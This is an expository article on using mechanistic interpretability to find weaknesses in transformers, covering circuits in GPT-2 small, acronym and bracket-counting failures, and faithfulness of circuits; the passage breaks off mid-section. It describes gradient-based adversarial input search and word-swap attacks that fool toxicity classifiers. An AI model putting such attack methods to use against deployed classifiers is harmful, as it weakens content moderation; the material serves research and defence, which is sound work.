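# Finding weaknesses in transformers by inspecting their internals: spurious features, brittle representations and failures of factual recall

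## What counts as a vulnerability, and how a transformer's internals are read

The transformer is the type of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and many programs that sort texts or images. It turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, reworks them over a series of layers, and reads an output off the last of them. Its weights are the numbers set by training, which stay the same from one input to the next. Anyone who has the model's files can record and overwrite every activation while the model runs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use this access to explain how a model arrives at its outputs, and some use it to find out where a model will go wrong.

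### Vulnerabilities and where they come from

A vulnerability is a class of inputs, which someone can describe, on which a model fails systematically, whether or not anyone exploits the failure. For example, a model has a vulnerability if it answers incorrectly whenever a question names the city before the country, but a single wrong answer about Oslo doesn't count as one.

Some vulnerabilities come from a spurious feature, a cue that accompanied the right answer in training but does not make it right. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked a language model where Paris is located, and it answered "France". It gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of parts of speech. The model may have followed the sentence pattern, or it may have memorised that Paris goes with France. To separate these explanations,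 they fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on data in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The tuned models completed 92 to 94% of the pairs correctly in the usual pattern, but only 40 to 51% when the pattern came from another area. Swapping key words for their opposites hardly lowered the score (90 to 93%). Nonsense lowered it to between 13 and 24%, so the meaningless Paris question is an extreme case, and the more common fault is failing to change the answer when a changed word should alter it.

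A brittle representation is an internal encoding that stops carrying its information after a change that should not matter. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, makes errors that may come from such a representation. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary", whatever object John gives. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports a test of GPT-2 small on 300 sentences of this form. The model missed the name in 42 of the 45 sentences with "the keys", but in only 19 of the 255 with other objects. Any first word other than the correct name counted as a miss, so a harmless "the" would count too. The paper does not establish what goes wrong inside the model, so a brittle representation is only a possible explanation.

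Factual recall means producing a fact from the weights rather than from the prompt, and it can fail even when the weights hold the fact. A model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but not who played their first gig there. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is. It counted a fact as stored if a model could reproduce it in its original Wikipedia context, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but without intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25 to 33%. The test examines only outputs, so "stored" means that a model can reproduce the fact in a favourable context, not that anyone has located it in the weights.

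### From tokens to logits

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small picks the right name. The sentence is short enough to trace through the whole model.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a row in a table, the embedding matrix, and adds a vector for the token's position. In GPT-2 small the result is a list of 768 numbers per token. This is the initial state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Write $h_\ell$ for that vector after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ for what the layer's attention heads add, and $m_\ell$ for what its MLP adds. Then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

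$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(a_\ell + m_\ell).$$

Because layers only ever add, the final vector is a sum, and one can ask what each term contributed to it.

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and every earlier one. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight that token gets. The weights add up to one, and the head writes the weighted average of the values into the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a wider layer of units called neurons, applies a simple non-linear function to each neuron, and projects the result back down. In their survey *Understanding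 AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which heads move information between tokens, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts.

The last step turns the vector $h_L$ into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The unembedding matrix holds one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$, and the token's score, or logit, is the dot product $h_L \cdot u_t$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John type, Wang and colleagues found that the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average and was higher in 99.3% of cases. The right name still got a probability of only 49%, because other words also receive some of the probability. That helps to explain why Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who required the exact name, report an accuracy of 79.7% on the same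 task.

### Reading activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from activations. Moghadasi and Ghaderi fitted one to the residual stream at layer 8 to predict whether GPT-2 small would miss the name. Given one failed and one successful sentence, it ranked the failed one as the likelier failure about 93% of the time. This doesn't show why the model fails, because 42 of the 61 failures contain the word "keys", and a classifier that does little more than detect that word will score well. A good probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also warns. The probe may extract the property in a way that has nothing to do with the model's own computation.

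Logit attribution measures how much each component directly adds to the score of a given output token. If $o_i$ is what head $i$ writes at the last token, its contribution to the logit of token $t$ is

$$o_i \cdot u_t,$$

and $o_i \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$ is its push towards Mary over John. Wang and colleagues compared these scores with where the heads attend. In a few late heads, the more attention a head gave to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name (the correlation was above 0.81). They called these "name mover heads". Two other heads copy names with the opposite sign and so lower the score of the right answer. The formula leaves out a final normalisation of the vector, which makes the scores approximate. A larger gap is that it counts direct contributions only. A head whose output serves other heads may score close to zero and still be indispensable.

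The logit lens multiplies the whole residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix to show what the model would output if it stopped there. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) class its results as correlational. They add that it is unreliable at the early layers of some models, because those layers do not encode information in the format that the unembedding matrix decodes.

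Probes and logit attribution both require the researcher to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i, \qquad \text{with most } \alpha_i = 0.$$

A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that corresponds to a concept. The dictionary of features has to be large because models appear to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a dictionary with 24,576 entries for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. Another language model then labels each feature based on the texts on which it is active.

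On the 300 sentences, feature 17,491 best separated failures from successes. It was about 56 times as active on failed sentences as on successful ones, and its label mentions cryptographic keys. GPT-2 small may represent the keys in John's hand as encryption keys, but there is no evidence so far that this confusion disrupts its choice of name. The label describes the texts on which the feature is active, and the 56-fold difference is a correlation. The dictionary made the signal easier to name, but its hundred best features predicted failures no better than the raw activations did.

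### Changing activations

To learn whether a component causes an output, a researcher has to interfere with that component. Activation patching does this by replacing the component's activation with its activation on another input. Rai and colleagues describe the method as three runs. The clean run uses the original sentence, and the corrupt run uses a variant that lacks the relevant information. For the John and Mary sentence, Wang and colleagues made the variant by substituting three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice and there is no right answer. In the third run, the researcher feeds in the clean sentence but overwrites one component's activation with its value from the corrupt run. If the gap between the two names' logits shrinks, the component was necessary for the answer. Patching in the other direction, from clean to corrupt, shows how much of the answer one component can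 restore on its own.

Wang and colleagues used a finer version, path patching, which changes what a head sends to one chosen destination and leaves its other effects alone. Overwriting the direct path from the name movers to the logits sharply reduced the gap. Working backwards, they found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) set the queries of the name movers and steer them away from John. Those four depend on earlier heads, active at the second "John", which register that this name has already occurred. The resulting circuit, the subset of components that carries out one task, has 26 heads. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other.

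The difference between the two inputs determines what a patch can reveal. If the corrupt sentences had also contained a repeated name, both runs would have included the information that one name is repeated, and the heads that carry it would have appeared to play no role.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average value to see what changes. Zero is an arbitrary value that later layers may never have received in training, so a collapse in performance may only mean that the model is in an unusual state. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing and used averages instead. Averages can also be unrealistic, as Rai and colleagues illustrate with activations that lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, where no real activation falls.

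Finding little effect from an ablation can also mislead. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the gap between the names shrank by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally do this job took over. The full circuit reproduces 87% of the model's gap, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently, which shows that the circuit is an incomplete account of the model.

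Ablation was also used to test the simplest version of the encryption-key explanation, that feature 17,491 causes the failures on "the keys". Moghadasi and Ghaderi subtracted the feature from the residual stream at every token of the 45 sentences with that phrase. If it caused the failures, the model should have recovered the right names, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct sentences to two. They also drew four more random sets of sentences. Failure rates on "the keys" were between 75 and 93% across all five sets, but feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original one. The failure is therefore real, but this explanation is wrong or at least insufficient. The cause may lie in an earlier layer or in several features together, and they tested neither possibility.

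### From a suspicion to a repair

To find vulnerabilities from a transformer's internals, researchers inspect the model, hypothesize what kind of input will make it fail, build such inputs, and test them on the unmodified model. If the model fails as predicted, they attempt a repair and test again.

Wang and colleagues carried out the first four steps. Their circuit distinguishes the two people by detecting which name occurs twice, so it should do worse when both do. When they put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. To check whether the extra length caused the errors, they also tried adding a sentence about John. The error rate was then 0.4%, which supports their hypothesis. They concede that someone could have found these inputs without the circuit,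 given enough effort, and that they do not fully understand the failure. They did not attempt a repair.

The method in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) first isolates the part of the model responsible for a task, then automatically generates adversarial examples (inputs slightly altered to make the model fail), and only then looks for the components that these inputs disrupt. The paper claims to be the first, to its authors' knowledge, to locate and understand vulnerabilities by examining a model's internals. Two years earlier, the test with the second Mary had already used a circuit to find an input on which the model fails, though it did little to trace that failure back to the attention heads responsible.

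A repair can mean retraining on the failing inputs, editing or ablating the component at fault, or removing a feature from the activations. Tests of the repaired model need to include ordinary inputs as well as the failing ones, since a component that causes errors on one class of inputs may be useful on the rest. Barez and colleagues caution that even good causal evidence for a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. One reason is that other parts of the model can restore the old behaviour after an edit, as when other heads took over the function of the ablated name movers.

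Red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail before others find them, usually works from outputs alone. The tester tries inputs, sees which ones fail, and varies those. This is fast, takes little effort, and finds real vulnerabilities, including the Paris pattern and the missing Boardwalk answer. In the loop, researchers use the model's internals to guess what to try and what to repair. To test whether this finds more failures than outside testing does, researchers plant flaws in models on purpose. As Barez and colleagues point out, output tests can confirm that a failure exists but not that it is absent. Two models may give identical answers on a test but compute them in different ways, one of them by a shortcut that breaks on other inputs. Inspection could in principle tell these two apart, but it takes far more labour and requires access to activations, which the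 companies behind closed models seldom give to outsiders.

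## GPT-2 Small and three-letter acronyms: tracing errors to one attention head

GPT-2 Small should complete "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" with "O". García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) worked out how the model gets such letters right in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*. They then looked for acronyms it gets wrong in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which they describe as the first paper of its kind.

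The first study used 800 made-up acronyms, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ)", which the model is unlikely to have memorised. Eight of the 144 attention heads account for most of the model's performance on this task. Four of these, the "letter mover heads", attend to the capital letter of the next word and copy it into the acronym. They are heads 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). The other four mainly pass along information about the preceding word. When every other head was set to its average output, the model did the task as well as the full model, or slightly better.

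### Finding the failures and the head behind them

The vulnerability study covers only the third letter. The team built acronyms from a public list of 91,000 nouns and kept those in which each word and each letter is a single token, as in "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ". They measured success by the logit difference,

$$\Delta = z_a - \max_{l \in \mathcal{L} \setminus \{a\}} z_l,$$

where $z_l$ is the logit of letter $l$, $a$ is the right letter and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of capital letters. If $\Delta$ is negative, the model prefers a wrong letter. In the first study the average was 2.22, which corresponds to odds of about nine to one over the closest rival.

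The next experiment patched activations one head at a time, using a corrupt input with a different noun as its third word. Patching heads 10.10, 8.11 and 9.9 lowered $\Delta$ the most. Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its capital letter.

Producing the right letter is harder here than in the first study, where the tokenizer split each word after its capital letter (" C" and "ane"), so a head could copy the letter's own token. " Amp" is a single token, so the model must have learned that it starts with an A. García-Carrasco and colleagues had confirmed the copying directly from the weights, but only for single-letter tokens.

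To find failures, they searched for third words that make the model choose the wrong letter. A gradient shows how to change a vector of numbers, but most vectors do not correspond to any word. The search therefore keeps a freely adjustable vector $P$ for the embeddings of the prompt and repeats three steps:

1. Replace each embedding in $P$ with the nearest embedding of a real token, which gives $P'$.
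2. Compute the gradient $G$, at $P'$, of a loss that is low when the model errs.
3. Update $P \leftarrow P - \alpha\, m\, G$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and the mask $m$ is 1 for the third word and 0 elsewhere.

The changes add up in $P$ until a different noun becomes the nearest one. After the last step, the program converts the result back into text. The team ran this in batches of 128 until they had 1,000 acronyms with a wrong third letter. They call these adversarial samples, but each just has a different noun at the end, and the correct letter changes with the noun.

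The case study uses the gradient instead of a brute-force search over words, on the grounds that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text. But only one word varies here, and it comes from a fixed list of one-token nouns, so running the model on every noun would have been feasible. That would also have given a failure rate for each letter, which the case study lacks.

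Instead, they compared how often each letter begins the third word among the failures ($p^{\text{adv}}$) and in the original data ($p^{\text{orig}}$):

$$\Delta p_i = \frac{p_i^{\text{adv}} - p_i^{\text{orig}}}{p_i^{\text{orig}}}.$$

The paper describes A and S as 6 and 3 times more likely among the failures. By its formula, these numbers are relative increases rather than ratios, and the chart's axis goes down to −1, which would be impossible for a ratio. A is therefore about seven times as common among the failures as in the original data, and S is about four times as common. These figures are not relative failure rates, because the gradient search did not pick nouns at random and may reach some more easily than others.

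The last step was logit attribution, starting with the failures on the letter A. All three heads found by patching lowered the correct letter's logit relative to that of the highest-scoring wrong letter, and head 10.10 lowered it by far the most. Of all the letters, head 10.10 raised the logit of Q the most. The results were the same for failures on S.

### Does head 10.10 cause the errors?

The search uses gradients through the whole model rather than the heads that patching had singled out, so it would have found the same failures if nobody had identified a circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by contrast, the researchers could predict a failure from a bracket-counting circuit before running any attack. Inspecting GPT-2 small located the error and revealed the push towards Q. The preference for Q might have been visible without inspecting the internals,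 since the model's outputs show which wrong letter it prefers.

The case study includes no causal test of whether head 10.10 produces the errors. Its patching experiments changed the head only on ordinary acronyms, where it helps the model. On the failing acronyms, the team measured the head's direct contribution but did not switch it off to see whether the model then predicted the right letter. They left repairs to future work. Removing the head would be risky, because it is one of the three that matter most for getting acronyms right.

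The head may also be passing on an error from an earlier layer, for instance one that encodes the spelling of " Amp" incorrectly. *Weight Patching* (2026) cautions that a component's importance in activation patching does not establish that its own weights implement the capability. Likewise, the head's importance in patching does not establish that its own weights cause the error.

A simpler explanation for the letter Q is that head 10.10 copies it from the second word. In the first study, this head also carried information about the preceding word's capital letter. The example "Slam Quick Amp" has a Q in its second word, and the dataset may contain many like it, because it includes only letter combinations that the tokenizer splits into three pieces, and those tend to be unusual. If most of the failures have a second word starting with Q, we can learn little about A or S from the head's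 output. Sorting the failures by their second letter would settle this, but the case study does not sort them this way.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, followed the same workflow and added the missing test. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers, to label comments as toxic or harmless. An attack that swaps a few words cut accuracy on the attacked comments to below 1%. They then zeroed each head's output in turn. On Jigsaw, a collection of Wikipedia comments, zeroing a single RoBERTa head raised accuracy on the attacked comments by 70.4 percentage points.

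The make-up of the attacked comments weakens this evidence that one head was responsible. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments were toxic. The attack on RoBERTa succeeded 2,415 times, so at least 1,832 of those successes (76%) were harmless comments that the model now called toxic. Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe the heads in question as selective detectors of toxic comments. Removing such a detector makes the model call more comments harmless, which alone would correct many of these errors.

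It would also explain a discrepancy in the reported loss of accuracy. According to the abstract, accuracy on ordinary comments falls by 0.6 points or less, but in the detailed results, zeroing this same head lowers accuracy by 11.58 points on a test set in which half of the comments are toxic. The results on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements, are more informative because about half of the attacked texts were toxic. Zeroing one head there recovered 23 to 24 points for both models, though retraining on additional data worked better.

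### How far to trust a circuit

Both acronym studies rely on heads found by patching on ordinary inputs. Researchers usually judge a circuit made of such heads by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's output when everything outside it is ablated. Average faithfulness can be high even if the circuit and the model disagree on some inputs.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for those inputs in three published circuits, among them the one for Mary and John. Their worst cases are ordinary sentences on which the model does fine and the circuit does not, so "adversarial" does not mean here that anything fools the model. They combined 1,000 sentences with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations, and for each of the million pairs they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities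 $M$ and the circuit's probabilities $C$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_t M(t) \log \frac{M(t)}{C(t)},$$

which is zero when the two agree exactly. For the circuit that picks names it was 5.15 on average and 14.64 at worst. The worst sentence was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model continued with "Tiffany" and the circuit with "them".

They suspect that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit, since a kiss or a necklace appears in six of the ten worst pairs. Gender may also play a part, because in all ten pairs the right answer is a woman's name and the sentence that supplied the replacements seems to mention only men. Mixing the sentences freely is a harsh test, but large outliers remained even when both sentences in a pair had the same object and place. A circuit for completing year ranges, such as "from the year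 1694 to 16", did much better. Its first choice matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

This test did not include the acronym circuit. The vulnerability study's final step is also less prone to the problem than its patching step, because the team ran logit attribution on the failing acronyms themselves and for every head in the model. They reported no such scores for the MLPs. The first study found that MLPs play no role in the task, but in that study the model did not have to know how a token is spelled.

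Faithfulness scores also depend on how the researcher ablates. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the figure of 87% for the Mary-and-John circuit. They ablated either whole heads or only the connections between them, replaced activations with either averages or activations from another sentence, and did this either at every token or only at some. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and others gave scores below zero. Scores also varied widely between sentences under any one method.

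Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Averages taken over many sentences of the same type preserve what those sentences share, including the information that a name comes next. The circuit then only has to select the right name, whereas if the researcher inserts zeros, it must also determine that a name is needed. García-Carrasco and colleagues used averages over acronyms, so their eight heads have been shown to pick the right letter when the model already has the information that a letter comes next.

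Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included the eight-head acronym circuit in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, which tests whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits. They swapped some of the circuit's heads for others to make rival circuits of the same size, scored them all for faithfulness, and checked on new prompts how often each gave the full model's answer. When they ablated with averages, the worse of two rivals scored higher on faithfulness in 20.2% of pairs. In those pairs, it agreed with the model 15.7 percentage points less often than the other circuit. The share of pairs in which the worse circuit scored higher was 33.8% when they ablated with zeros and 7.8% when they used activations from other prompts.

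The lowest of these rates is probably the fairest. Geng and colleagues also used activations from other prompts when they measured agreement with the model, so the other two methods are at a disadvantage. Even so, a good faithfulness score is a weak reason to choose one set of eight heads over a similar set.

Evidence is mixed on whether a circuit stays the same when the examples change. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can change the discovered circuit unpredictably. The paper proposes a procedure that guarantees stability against a set number of such changes. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports much more stable circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things. Across three sets of examples, the circuits found in each of four models overlapped by 80 to 100%. But all three sets came from the same task,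 so the overlap does not show whether those circuits still describe the model on inputs chosen to make it fail.

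## A bracket-counting circuit whose failure could be predicted

A flat Python list such as `[5, 3]` ends with one square bracket, and a nested list such as `[[5, 3]]` ends with two. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI traced how a small language model chooses between these endings. They found that the model averages over the text instead of counting, which let them predict two kinds of input on which it would fail. The acronym study, by contrast, found its failures by gradient search.

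### Models with few connections

Ordinary transformers are dense, meaning that almost all their weights are nonzero. Every neuron can read from and write to every channel, or entry, of the residual stream vector, so a single concept tends to spread over many neurons and channels. Gao and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2 but with far fewer connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code written by versions of GPT-4, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

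To find circuits, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. They gave every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a read from or write to a residual channel) an on/off switch. For each task, they trained the switches to reach a fixed level of performance with as few nodes as possible. A switched-off node is held at its average value over all the code in the training data, which is a stricter test than using its average over examples of the task alone.

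The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models that predict code equally well. Ablating just the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged the full model's performance on the task.

### From brackets to a decision

The bracket circuit first detects opening brackets. The embedding of "[" writes to three residual channels, and attention head 125 in layer 2 sums these channels in one of its value channels. The resulting value is high at every opening bracket.

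The same head then averages the detector over the text. An attention head normally gives token $j$ the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot k_i}},$$

where $q$ is the query of the current token, $k_j$ is the key of token $j$ and $n$ is the number of tokens so far. In head 125 the query is close to zero and the keys are constant, so every token gets a weight of about $1/n$. If we simplify and let the detector be 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, a text with $b$ opening brackets gives

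$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j = \frac{b}{n}.$$

The head writes this number to residual channel 1249. The number is strictly the density of opening brackets, though the team calls it the nesting depth. Their description includes no step that subtracts a bracket once it closes.

Head 80 in layer 4 turns the density into a decision. It uses $d$ as its query, and it has an attention sink, an extra learned term $s$ that absorbs attention without contributing any value. The share of attention that goes to real tokens is

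$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}{e^{s} + \sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}, \qquad \text{with } q \text{ proportional to } d.$$

When $d$ is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention, so the head writes almost nothing and the model outputs "]". When $d$ is high, the real tokens outweigh the sink, and the head writes a positive value that makes the model output "]]". The exponentials make the switch abrupt, so the head acts as a threshold on $d$.

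This circuit uses 6 channels, which 283 edges (single nonzero weights) connect to the rest of the network. Most of these edges play no part in the team's explanation, and their simplified diagram shows only four. The team also left out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, with another 1,217 edges, because these seemed to repeat or amplify what the circuit already does. To check this, they replaced the omitted contributions with simple linear functions. This raised the model's loss on ordinary code by about a fifth as much as deleting the contributions did, so the omitted parts are mostly but not entirely redundant.

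The number of edges affects how easily someone could find such a circuit without knowing what to look for. A simpler circuit in the same paper, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 41 edges to the rest of its network and uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could trace that circuit without examples of the task, but they doubt this is true of the bracket circuit.

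### Two failures that follow from averaging

Both failures follow from $d = b/n$. Suppose that the threshold is 0.15 (the numbers here are invented for illustration).

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | nested (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | flat (wrong) |
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | flat (right) |
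| The same flat list after a comment with three unmatched brackets | 4 | 16 | 0.25 | nested (wrong) |

The long nested list fails because extra tokens lower the average, which the team calls context dilution. The flat list fails because the head averages over everything before the current token, including unrelated comments.

A fixed threshold $\theta$ can tell one bracket from two only while

$$\frac{1}{n} < \theta < \frac{2}{n}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{1}{\theta} < n < \frac{2}{\theta}.$$

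With a threshold of 0.15, this holds from 7 to 13 tokens. Whatever the threshold, the longest text the circuit handles is only about twice as long as the shortest. Real nested lists often have several rows, and each row adds an opening bracket, which keeps the density up. Dilution should therefore be worst for nested lists with few, long rows. Ordinary code before a short nested list should have the same effect, since the head does not distinguish between tokens inside and outside the list.

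### Tests on the full model

Gao and colleagues tested the second failure by placing a comment with an unmatched opening bracket above the flat list `values = [5, 3, 11, 3, 12`. The model closed the list with two brackets. They report one example and no error rate.

They tested dilution on the unpruned model, with nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the activation of channel 1249 and the probability of the correct ending both fell, until the model preferred a single bracket. This is a correlation, and any quantity that shrinks with length would show it too. A more direct test would be to raise the channel's activation on a long list to its short-list value and check whether the model prefers the correct ending again.

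A tester who had never seen the circuit might well try long lists or stray brackets anyway. A less obvious prediction from the circuit is that the two attacks should cancel out. In the invented numbers, placing an 8-token comment with six unmatched brackets before the 40-token nested list brings the average to 8/48, or about 0.17, so the model should close the list correctly again. If it did, that would be better evidence for the averaging mechanism than either failure on its own.

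Such evidence matters because pruning can produce circuits that the full model does not use. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the method on three language tasks. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than dense ones on two of the tasks, with mixed results on the third. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

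In another of Drori's tests, the full model had to pick "him" or "her" to match the gender of the first of two people. It was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Drori pruned the model using only sentences where the two genders differed, and many of the resulting circuits got nearly all the same-gender sentences wrong. They had apparently learned to pick the opposite of the second person's gender.

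Drori replaced the pruned activations with zeros, which gave smaller circuits, but now suspects that averages would have been more faithful. Drori did not examine the bracket circuit. Predictions based on that circuit also held for the full model on inputs unlike those used for pruning, a test that the pronoun circuits failed.

### Do dense models fail for the same reason?

Gao and colleagues write that the attack also works on dense models of similar ability, and they conclude that it isn't caused by a quirk of sparse models. They give little evidence for this. The claim appears in one sentence of the text and one of a caption, and they don't report error rates or how many models they tested. OpenAI's first version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, released four days earlier, does not include the claim.

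Even a high error rate would not explain why the dense models fail. The team has a tool that could help, which they call a bridge. They train a sparse model alongside a dense one, along with maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. They can then change one understandable channel in the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense model. When they did this with a channel for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quote. On a second task, the effect was weaker but in the expected direction. They did not report a bridge experiment on bracket counting.

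Earlier work shows a dense transformer averaging instead of counting. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), a five-layer model had to track a position on a circle. It scored 61.9%, compared with 20% for guessing, and failed on very long sequences. The researchers found that its attention weights were constant across the whole sequence, which gives a symbol's frequency rather than its count.

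*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that attention preserves only the ratio of different tokens if the model has no positional encodings and no causal mask (the rule that a token cannot attend to later ones). Such a model represents "10" and "1100" identically. Most of the sparse models also lack positional encodings, but they have a causal mask, so the proof does not apply to them directly.

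Evidence from larger language models gives less support to dilution as a general explanation. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024), Google's Gemma 2 2B made larger counting errors on longer sequences, even when it wrote out its count step by step. That fits dilution but could have other causes. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) compares word lists that five Llama and Qwen models miscount with lists they count correctly. Attention was spread almost equally over both, so it does not explain the difference. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that differently trained models give different wrong numbers for the same prompt. Dilution would predict similar errors that grow with length.

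*Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) attributes such counting failures to the softmax. To count, a head would have to give every matching item a weight of 1 and add them up, but softmax forces the weights to sum to one. Removing this constraint would mean changing the architecture, but an ordinary transformer could in principle work around it. A second head could average a signal that is present only at the first token, which gives $1/n$, and a later layer could check whether $b/n$ exceeds 1.5 times that value. This rule is correct at any length, but the margin shrinks as the text grows, so a real model might still make mistakes on very long inputs. Gao and colleagues did not report trying a repair.

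### Costs and follow-up work

So far, the method has explained only toy tasks. The team chose three circuits because they looked simple and spent about a researcher-day interpreting each by hand. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors work best on dense blocks of numbers. The team also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao describes the main goal as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, and thinks it unlikely that anyone will train frontier models this way. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that the approach is not guaranteed to extend to more capable systems.

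Most of what goes on in a sparse model also remains unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, switched off single weights and had a language model write a short rule for when each one matters. They accepted a rule only if it also worked on new text. In OpenAI's sparse code model, only 15% of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that passed, though this is far more than the 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

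Removing weights from a trained model does not seem to be an easy substitute for training it to be sparse. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a trained image model slightly increased the size of the circuits needed to reproduce the model equally well.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take a different route to the same kind of circuit. They keep the trained dense model and approximate its weight matrices as products of two sparse ones,

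$$W \approx AB.$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others, and researchers can switch these units off one at a time. Fitting the factors took less than 1% of the data that competing methods needed to represent the model equally well. The method also worked on a single matrix of Qwen3.5-27B. Yan and colleagues judged their circuits by how well the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour and how much damage removing them does. They did not test whether these circuits, like the bracket circuit, predict new failures.

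## How overlapping features make a model easier to fool

The bracket circuit failed because it averaged instead of counting. Other vulnerabilities may come from how models store features, regardless of what they compute with them. Features in superposition overlap because the model has more features than dimensions, so an attacker can change the reading of one feature by slightly changing others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in very small networks and found that it made them easier to attack.

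### Five features in two dimensions

Their toy model takes a list $x$ of $n$ made-up features, compresses it into $m$ numbers and tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

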